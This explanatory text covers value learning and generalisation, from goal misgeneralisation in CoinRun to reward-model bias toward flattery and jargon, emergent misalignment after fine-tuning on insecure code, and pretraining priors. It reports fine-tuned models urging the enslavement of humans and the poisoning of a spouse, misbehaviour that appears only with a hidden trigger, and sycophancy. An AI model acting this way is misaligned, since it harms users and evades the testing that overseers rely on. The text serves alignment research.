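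The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than following the rule "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports "go right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had generalised differently from the same training levels.

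The remedy was to add training levels in which the two goals conflict. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where Langosco and colleagues put a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a growing region around the corner, agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

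An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so success rates can be misleading. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right. When the coin was moved, this agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and kept moving right past it.

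### How many conflicting cases training needs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both throughout the training distributions. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those distributions. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

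A perfect Bayesian learner would need only a few cases where two goals conflict to tell them apart, but neural networks can need many more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and training accepts any agent whose average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the intended goal conflicts with another goal in only 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the intended goal only in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may accept it.

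They tested this in three simple grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until conflicting levels made up around 10% of the total. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The share needed depends on the task, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a safe share for every task.

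Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A second process that keeps selecting levels with high regret will therefore find the ones where the two goals conflict, without anyone specifying the wrong goal. They prove that an agent which keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible at the intended goal in any mix of the available levels.

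In practice, regret-based training usually needed fewer conflicting levels than ordinary training. The strongest version worked even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels was conflicting, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. When the method had to estimate that score from earlier play, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest task, because agents rarely scored highly by chance in the conflicting levels. If there were no conflicting levels to begin with, the method could succeed only if it could create them by editing other levels.

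Researchers can also use conflicting cases to measure what an agent has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, running each choice 100 times. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

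Agents that trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents learned to value the second object's shape much less than they would have otherwise. This suggests that contrasting examples may have less effect if developers add them after an agent has learned to rely on the wrong feature. Brown and Young did not test this directly, and they used small networks in a toy setting, with one training run per agent.

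Their method for predicting an agent's choices from its training history is also promising. When fitted only to agents trained on a single object, it could still predict the choices of agents trained on two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) begins with the coin example and proposes measuring how far models seek reward by giving them contrasting beliefs. Beliefs can separate goals much as a moved coin does, since a model that wants reward and one that wants to do the task well may behave alike until they believe the two goals conflict.

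### Length, jargon and flattery

In preference data for language models, any feature that often accompanies a good answer plays the same role as the coin's position. Developers use these human judgements to train a reward model that scores answers, then use the scores to train another model. Careful answers are often longer than careless ones, so the reward model may learn to reward length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five such features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. For each feature they produced 100 pairs of answers, asked three people to judge each pair, and took the majority verdict. They compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models.

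On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These leanings are modest, but the models' judgements followed the five features much more closely than people's did. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between judgements and features was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for the human judges. The training data probably contributed to this, though the language models underlying the reward models may already have had similar leanings.

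Bharadwaj and colleagues next made contrasting pairs by taking existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and rewriting the rejected answer to include it. The rewritten answer was still marked as rejected, so a model that favoured jargon would get some of these pairs wrong. After further training on a mix of these and ordinary pairs, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general test of reward models.

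| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Excessive agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models already favoured flattering answers less often than people did, and lists about as often. The design of the pairs makes this kind of error likely because the added feature always appeared in the worse answer. "Ignore lists" and "penalise lists" therefore fit the new pairs equally well. To separate these rules, developers would need pairs in which the better answer has the list, or in which the list makes no difference.

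*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training examples that pair two answers to one question with an unrelated question. It labels each pair a tie, because neither answer is any use. A reward model that still gives extra points for bullet points will get this kind of example wrong. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead changes the reward model, separating the information that should affect the score from the information that shouldn't. The resulting model's scores hardly varied with the length of mathematical answers. When the researchers added flattering phrases to the test answers, its accuracy fell by an average of only 1.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 on unfamiliar kinds.

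Both methods depend on someone's judgement about which features should count. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did, so lists may not be a distraction from what people want. Training the models against lists made them match people's preferences less closely.

### Why hard decisions are more informative

People's ordinary decisions, particularly difficult ones, also separate candidate values. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having a heart attack incurs a loss of *c*, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. The observer wants to learn *c*, which expresses how the doctor weighs one mistake against the other.

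If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, treating the patient has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*c*, and not treating has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *c*). Treating is therefore at least as good as not treating when *q* ≥ *c*. A doctor with *c* = 0.1, who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, will treat anyone whose risk is 10% or more. A doctor with *c* = 0.4 will treat only those whose risk is 40% or more. Both treat a patient with a 95% risk and send home one with a 1% risk, but an observer can tell them apart from a single patient with a 25% risk, because only the first doctor will treat that patient.

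Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within *ε*, with a probability of error no greater than *δ*:

*m* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (*p* × *ε*)

Here *p* measures how many patients have a risk close to the doctor's threshold, and equals 1 if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, the observer needs 74 decisions to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the number rises to 738. If every patient's risk is either 0 or 1, no number of decisions is enough.

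The result assumes that the observer knows each patient's true risk given the information available, and that the doctor is trying to minimise expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell relax the requirement that the doctor does this perfectly. Under some technical conditions, an observer can still estimate *c* as precisely as they like when the doctor ignores part of the evidence, even without knowing which part, although this may require observing many more decisions.

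This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because Laidlaw and Russell limit the kinds of mistake the doctor can make. Suppose a doctor with *c* = 0.2 believes that every patient's risk is twice what it really is. This doctor will start treating patients at a true risk of 10%, and an observer who doesn't know about the false belief will conclude that *c* is 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not minimise expected cost at all.

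Close decisions reveal much more about a person's values when the facts are unclear than when the preferences themselves are unclear. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is having a heart attack can still have a settled view of how bad each possible mistake would be, and the doctor's decision is evidence of that view. Someone who answers a survey question without having an opinion has no settled view for the answer to reveal.

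### What contrasting examples require

Developers usually have to know which candidates they want to separate before they can write contrasting examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues could write pairs about jargon because they already suspected that reward models favoured it. If twenty known features each affected the score separately, twenty sets of pairs might be enough to deal with them. But none of those pairs is designed to test a feature that nobody has noticed, and that feature may accompany quality in the new examples as it did in the old ones. Algorithms can suggest some candidates, but people still have to decide which match what they want.

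Regret-based training avoids the need for a list only if developers can train the agent in the conflicting cases and the reward is correct there, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze, where a program can check the cheese's location. They point out that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. For human preferences, someone has to supply the right answer, and a person who approves calendar changes without looking closely will give unreliable answers no matter which requests the developers choose.

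Some cases where candidate values conflict may be impossible to collect. Suppose developers want to know whether people value making their own decisions, or only the good results their decisions tend to bring. A clear test would be to ask people who had lived with a machine that reliably made better choices than they did about work, money and family. Hardly anyone has lived like that, so raters would have to imagine it, and their answers could easily depend on the question's wording.

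## How the learning procedure favours some generalisations

Developers sometimes cannot collect cases in which two candidate generalisations conflict, but a trained system will still act when it meets one. In CoinRun, the training rewards did not distinguish running right from seeking the coin, yet the agents ran right when the two conflicted. Something in the learning procedure favoured that behaviour, and in small enough models we can identify the cause of such a preference.

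### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model has to output a number *s*, which is always +1 or −1. It receives two features, *x*₁ = 3*s* and *x*₂ = *s*, and multiplies each by a weight:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Any pair of weights with 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 gives the right answer on every training example. The model could use only the first feature, with weights (1/3, 0), only the second, with weights (0, 1), or any of infinitely many combinations of the two.

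Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. With squared error, each adjustment to a weight is proportional to the size of its feature. The first feature is three times as large as the second, so the first weight changes three times as fast. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 until the error reaches zero at (0.3, 0.1). These are also the smallest weights that fit, as measured by the sum of their squares, which is 0.1, compared with 0.11 for the first feature alone and 1 for the second alone.

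When the features conflict, with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows the first feature. More training examples like the original ones would not change this, because the error on them is already zero.

If we swap the scales, so that *x*₁ = *s* and *x*₂ = 3*s*, gradient descent finds (0.1, 0.3) instead. When the first feature is 1 and the second is −3, the output is −0.8, which has the same sign as the second feature. Both versions contain the same information in different units. In a calendar assistant built like this, recording free mornings in minutes instead of hours would make that feature 60 times as large, which could determine whether the assistant protects the woman's mornings or her long blocks of time.

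The starting weights also affect which generalisation the model learns. Suppose the original model starts with weights (0, 0.5) because earlier training taught it to use the second feature. Gradient descent then stops at (0.15, 0.55), and the output in the conflicting case is −0.1, so the model narrowly favours the smaller feature. Fine-tuning a language model also starts from weights shaped by earlier training. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) gives the general formula for the smallest change that fits the new examples, if the network behaves roughly linearly near its starting weights.

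Large networks are not linear, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) cautions that proofs about smallest weights mostly hold in restricted settings. For large networks, the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

### What counts as simple

Those experiments suggest that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn a simple function when many functions fit the training data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work from 2018 onwards showing that networks favour simple functions even before training. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites results from 2023 and 2024. In these, two-layer networks tended to use only a few combinations of their inputs, and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned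 simple interactions between inputs before complicated ones.

In recent work, researchers still accept these findings but have not agreed on what "simple" means. Some measure how straight the boundary is between a network's answers, and others measure how few inputs the network uses. These measures can give different results, since a rule that uses a single input may still switch between yes and no many times as that input grows.

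Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe a rule. Their idealised learner picks the rule *p* with the lowest total cost,

cost(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's description, *N* the number of training examples and *D*(*p*) the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly.

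They use the example of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so a network can do well by looking at the background. It could also use the bird's body, or combine everything in the picture, including clues about where someone took it. With some invented numbers, the best rule changes twice as the data grow:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per photo | Total for 1,000 photos | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
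|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.3 | **400** | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Body | 500 | 0.1 | 600 | **1,500** | 10,500 |
| Everything | 5,500 | 0 | 5,500 | 5,500 | **5,500** |

When a learner has few photographs from which to learn to tell land birds from water birds, it uses the background and mistakes a duck on a lawn for a land bird. With more photographs, it uses the bird's body, which works anywhere. With a very large number, it learns the peculiarities of the places in the training set and may fail in a new place. More data can therefore make the learner's rule better or worse for new situations. If background and body agreed in every photograph, both rules would fit the photographs equally well, and the learner would choose the shorter rule however many photographs it had.

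Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, adding colours that a network could easily use and watermarks that it would have to memorise. The networks moved from one kind of rule to another in the order the theory predicted. This controlled test on small images doesn't show that large language models follow the same formula.

Most people would automatically sort the birds by their bodies because they already have a concept of a bird. A network that starts from pixels can pick out a patch of blue much more easily than a bird's body. Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule's description depends on the learner, since a learning algorithm may have knowledge built in. This is the "grue" problem again, except that here the network's design and earlier training determine the language in which rules are described. A rule such as "do what she would want if she knew the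 facts" is short in English but may be very long in terms of what a particular network can already compute.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues came across a much stranger generalisation while studying how well language models understand themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming examples. Each paired an ordinary request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with an answer containing a security flaw that no label or comment mentioned.

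The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, including what it wished for, what to do when bored and what to do about a husband the user was tired of. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested taking expired medication and proposed baking the husband muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers called this behaviour emergent misalignment.

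Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only about 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than the trained GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when asked to answer in code.

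At least two generalisations fit the 6,000 examples: "write insecure code" and "harm people who trust you". The controls reported in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* help to explain why the model learned the broader one. When the researchers kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code, the model showed no misalignment in their tests. It also showed none when they kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for educational purposes. A helpful assistant would write the same code if the user had an innocent reason for requesting it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a similar method, with prompts that ask for an unwanted trait during training so that it appears less often afterwards.

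The amount and form of the data also mattered. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. When a model wrote insecure code only if the request contained a trigger, its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so ordinary testing would have missed it.

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect many times. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not after training on the correct ones. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. Rewarding bad answers through reinforcement learning also produced the effect. A reward is a single number and conveys much less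 information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues think that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The educational control is harder to reproduce in small models. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on both versions of the code. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the original requests and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with the educational ones. These rates are low and come from one model, so they don't overturn the original result, but they suggest that a model may need a certain level of ability before the user's reason makes a difference.

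### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning rarely has such a narrow effect. They had already produced cleaner examples of the broader change by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. These models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the change appeared in Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, and that even a very small adapter, an add-on that changes a model's weights in only a restricted way, was enough to produce it.

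To obtain a narrowly misaligned model, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's answers have moved from the original model's. The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't usually reach it. They compared it with the broadly misaligned solution on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the training data well, and stable if it still fits after small disturbances to those weights. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution had a lower training error, was more stable and had more influence on the kind of text the model saw in pretraining.

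The two-feature model shows why efficiency matters. A solution that relies only on the smaller feature fits every example, but the squared size of its weights is ten times that of the solution gradient descent finds. Similarly, a model can represent "give bad advice, but only about medicine" only by adding an exception to "give bad advice", and nothing in the medical examples rewards the exception. The KL penalty does reward it, because it discourages changes in behaviour elsewhere. The penalty is extra information from the researchers, much like a set of contrasting examples.

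Changing the details of training does not easily produce the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for a run that fitted the financial data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere, and found no convincing example. They tried only a few kinds of schedule, so other methods may still produce such a solution.

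Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular pattern across five models. They compared the share of unsafe answers in the training subject, *p*_in, with the share in another subject, *p*_out, and found that

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope *β* expresses how strongly unsafe behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For medical training and questions about home repairs, one line accounted for 97% of the variation between models and settings. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, typically accounting for about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe answers.

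Changing most of the usual settings only moved models along this line. A lower learning rate or a penalty on large weights reduced the unsafe answers about home repairs, but mainly because the model had learned less from the medical data. Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope, which was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The same restriction made almost no difference to sycophancy, or excessive flattery, which spread to new subjects as readily as if those subjects had been in the training data.

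### Odd results from harmless data

Broad generalisation doesn't require harmful examples. Before the work on code, Evans and colleagues trained a model on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The model then described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although no such words appeared in the training data. That seems a reasonable inference from the choices, but other results are harder to justify. A model fine-tuned on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, recommended stealing and cheating when asked how to make quick money. Anders Woodruff reported in 2025 that training a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, could also cause emergent misalignment.

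A model can pick up a preference from data that has no visible connection to it. In Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, the engineer Dorothea Kolossa describes an experiment in which one model learned to imitate another that had a preference for owls. The imitating model picked up this preference even when its training data consisted only of number sequences.

Researchers disagree about how often harmless data causes misalignment. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, in the same collection of comments, concludes from Betley and colleagues' results that fine-tuning on secure code and other harmless data practically never causes it. However, Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions and found some broad misalignment even with the answers that had the most votes. The answers with the most negative votes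 caused more. Chemistry answers may discuss dangerous substances, so this is not an ideal test of harmless data. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Competing explanations

Fine-tuning may sometimes produce malicious answers partly by erasing the safety training that had suppressed them, but this can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It did not show general misalignment beforehand, but it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

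A more popular explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from human text, and that bad examples strengthen the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into distinct features, and found a feature they interpreted as a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In one of these models, strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random had almost no effect.

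To test this idea, Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in a model without any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the structure existed before fine-tuning and can produce misaligned answers. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't separate learning that advice from becoming broadly misaligned.

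Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to describing emergent misalignment as an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, roughly halved misalignment on average.

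Different datasets sometimes produced different internal changes. In one model, the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but those associated with bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

Li and colleagues' evidence counts against the idea that a single switch turns a model evil, but it fits the view that a model has several harmful characters and different data strengthen different ones. Most of Wang and colleagues' datasets consisted of advice, and Li and colleagues also found shared directions in advice datasets. Distance helps to predict which questions will get a malicious answer, but it doesn't explain why training on incorrect medical advice leads to malice on other subjects and not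 just to more incorrect answers. Explaining that still seems to require some account of what the model learned to associate with bad advice during pretraining.

Reddy and colleagues compared the weight changes that individual training examples would cause with those that malicious answers would cause. The changes from insecure code were closer to those from malicious answers than the changes from secure code were in 60% of random comparisons for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. They measured this after the models had become misaligned, so the resemblance could be a result of the training as well as a cause of the misalignment. Nadaf measured the first training step and found that insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards malicious answers than its educational version did. But ordinary chat data pushed the model slightly more in that direction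 than insecure code did, so the direction of the first step cannot explain the misalignment by itself.

Nearly all the 2026 experiments use open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far their detailed findings apply to the largest current systems. Röttger thinks larger models could plausibly be more affected, because they learn more abstract associations.

### Whether people would endorse the choice

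When several rules fit the data, the one a learning procedure picks can depend on the scale of its features, its starting weights and how easily it represents each rule. None of these measures what people want. The two-feature model followed the first feature because its numbers were larger, and would have done so whether or not that feature was the one that mattered.

Training a model on one subject can also improve its behaviour on others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Harmless examples from an unrelated subject could also reverse it. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to be truthful in one area made it more accurate in others. Developers would usually want honesty to spread from medical questions to financial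 ones, but would not want a taste for recorder music to affect the model's other behaviour. Gradient descent does not distinguish between these cases unless someone builds the distinction into the data, the penalty or the starting weights.

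## What pretraining on human text contributes

A language model learns a great deal about human values before anyone rates its answers. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. Doing this well requires some grasp of what people want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows.

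This knowledge acts as a prior for whatever developers train the model to do next. A calendar assistant trained from random weights would start with no concept of a school run, so it would need an enormous number of examples before it could represent that explanation at all. A pretrained model can represent it from the start because its training text described thousands of school runs.

### Love and freedom

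Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on human judgements. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the original model's leanings survive this training in ten leading open reward models, some built from Llama and others from Gemma.

Their method works because a model reads and writes using a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words and word fragments. A program can therefore ask a question and record the score for every token as the answer. In earlier work, Christian and others asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data.

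To measure such differences without choosing the words themselves, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had already validated. One list contains 263 words about agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), or communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For "the best thing", agency words ranked higher with the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher with the Gemma-based ones. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed, which would not happen if the models gave certain words high scores whatever the question.

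Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a value of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

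The evidence is weaker for a second list, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Only the results for care clearly reversed between best and worst. The models that ranked words about authority, loyalty or sanctity higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, so those differences may reflect vocabulary more than values.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference in the underlying language models. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers compared the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities, for 82 nouns in a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. They found the same split between agency and communion, including the reversal, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the versions that had only been pretrained. The difference was therefore present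 before either model had learned from any preference data.

They also used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a model starts with probability π_base(*y* | *x*) of giving answer *y* to question *x*, then ideal training on a reward *r* produces

π_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(*β* *r*(*x*, *y*))

where *β* sets how strongly the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model in the place of the prior. The formula also works backwards, so for any two models we can calculate a reward that would turn one into the other. For the reward that would turn the small Gemma into the small Llama, adjusted to ignore words that neither would use, the highest score went to "Freedom". The lowest went to a formatting symbol, followed by "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers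 tried, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

Pretraining therefore affects the result both by supplying π_base, as developers expect, and by influencing *r*, which is supposed to represent human raters' judgements.

Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both starting points, using identical settings and the same data. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another. In the run they followed closely, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The source of the data made little difference, but shrinking the gap substantially took around 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many pairs did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and either of the others. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly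 after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

One likely reason for needing so many pairs is that few of them involve a choice between something like love and something like freedom. Most would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question, like the calendar assistant's repeated approvals. The study mostly concerns one-word answers, which are very different from advice about someone's life, and it doesn't identify the documents that made Llama and Gemma differ. Neither leaning is a mistake, since reasonable people disagree about how much freedom matters compared with love, but a developer who chooses one of these models for its price or speed also gets its leaning.

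### Why feedback might only have to point

A strong prior can also make value learning much easier. If a model already represents honesty and kindness, feedback only has to indicate which of these concepts the model should act on, rather than teach them from examples.

The researcher John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but nothing in it would distinguish them from everything else. Yet neural networks trained to predict data often develop a simple internal signal for "tree". Wentworth attributes this to the concept being a natural abstraction, which keeps the information about a tree that matters at a distance and discards the rest. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way. He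 has since clarified that he meant the things people care about, and that he is less sure about "human values" as a concept.

We can calculate how much evidence a good prior saves. One bit of evidence doubles a candidate's odds against all its rivals combined. A candidate with prior probability *p* therefore reaches even odds after

log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) bits.

A candidate with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs about 10 bits of evidence, and one with a prior of 2 to the power of minus 1,000 needs about 1,000 bits. The first might be a concept that the model already uses, and the second a rule that it would have to assemble from 1,000 separate yes/no choices. If the calendar assistant asks about requests on which the candidates conflict, and 10% of the woman's answers are slips, each answer supplies log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits. The first candidate would then need four consistent answers, and the second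 would need 316.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in real models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score on a task, counting any training examples, prompts or new weights as part of the program. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But models that had only been through pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and later training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. So a pretrained model can contain the knowledge relevant to a task and still need a lot more information to apply it well.

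These figures are upper limits, since a shorter program may always exist. The study tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, which all have a scoring rule. A person's values have no such rule, so the study supports the general idea of pointing but does not show how many bits it would take to point at what someone wants.

Pretraining also makes many unwanted concepts easy to point to. Human text contains a lot of flattery, manipulation and revenge, and a model has to represent these to predict it well. Some of this knowledge is useful, because a system can't recognise a scam without a concept of one. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* tentatively suggests that values common in pretraining text may be easier to teach, because the model only has to learn a pointer to them. If so, any value people often write about would be easier to teach,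 whether or not they think it is good.

An awkward rival to "what is good for this person" is "what a rater would approve of". Suppose pretraining gives the first a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the second a prior of 1 in 100. If both predict the same ratings, the odds stay at ten to one in favour of rater approval. When raters make mistakes, those odds rise further, because only the second candidate predicts the mistakes.

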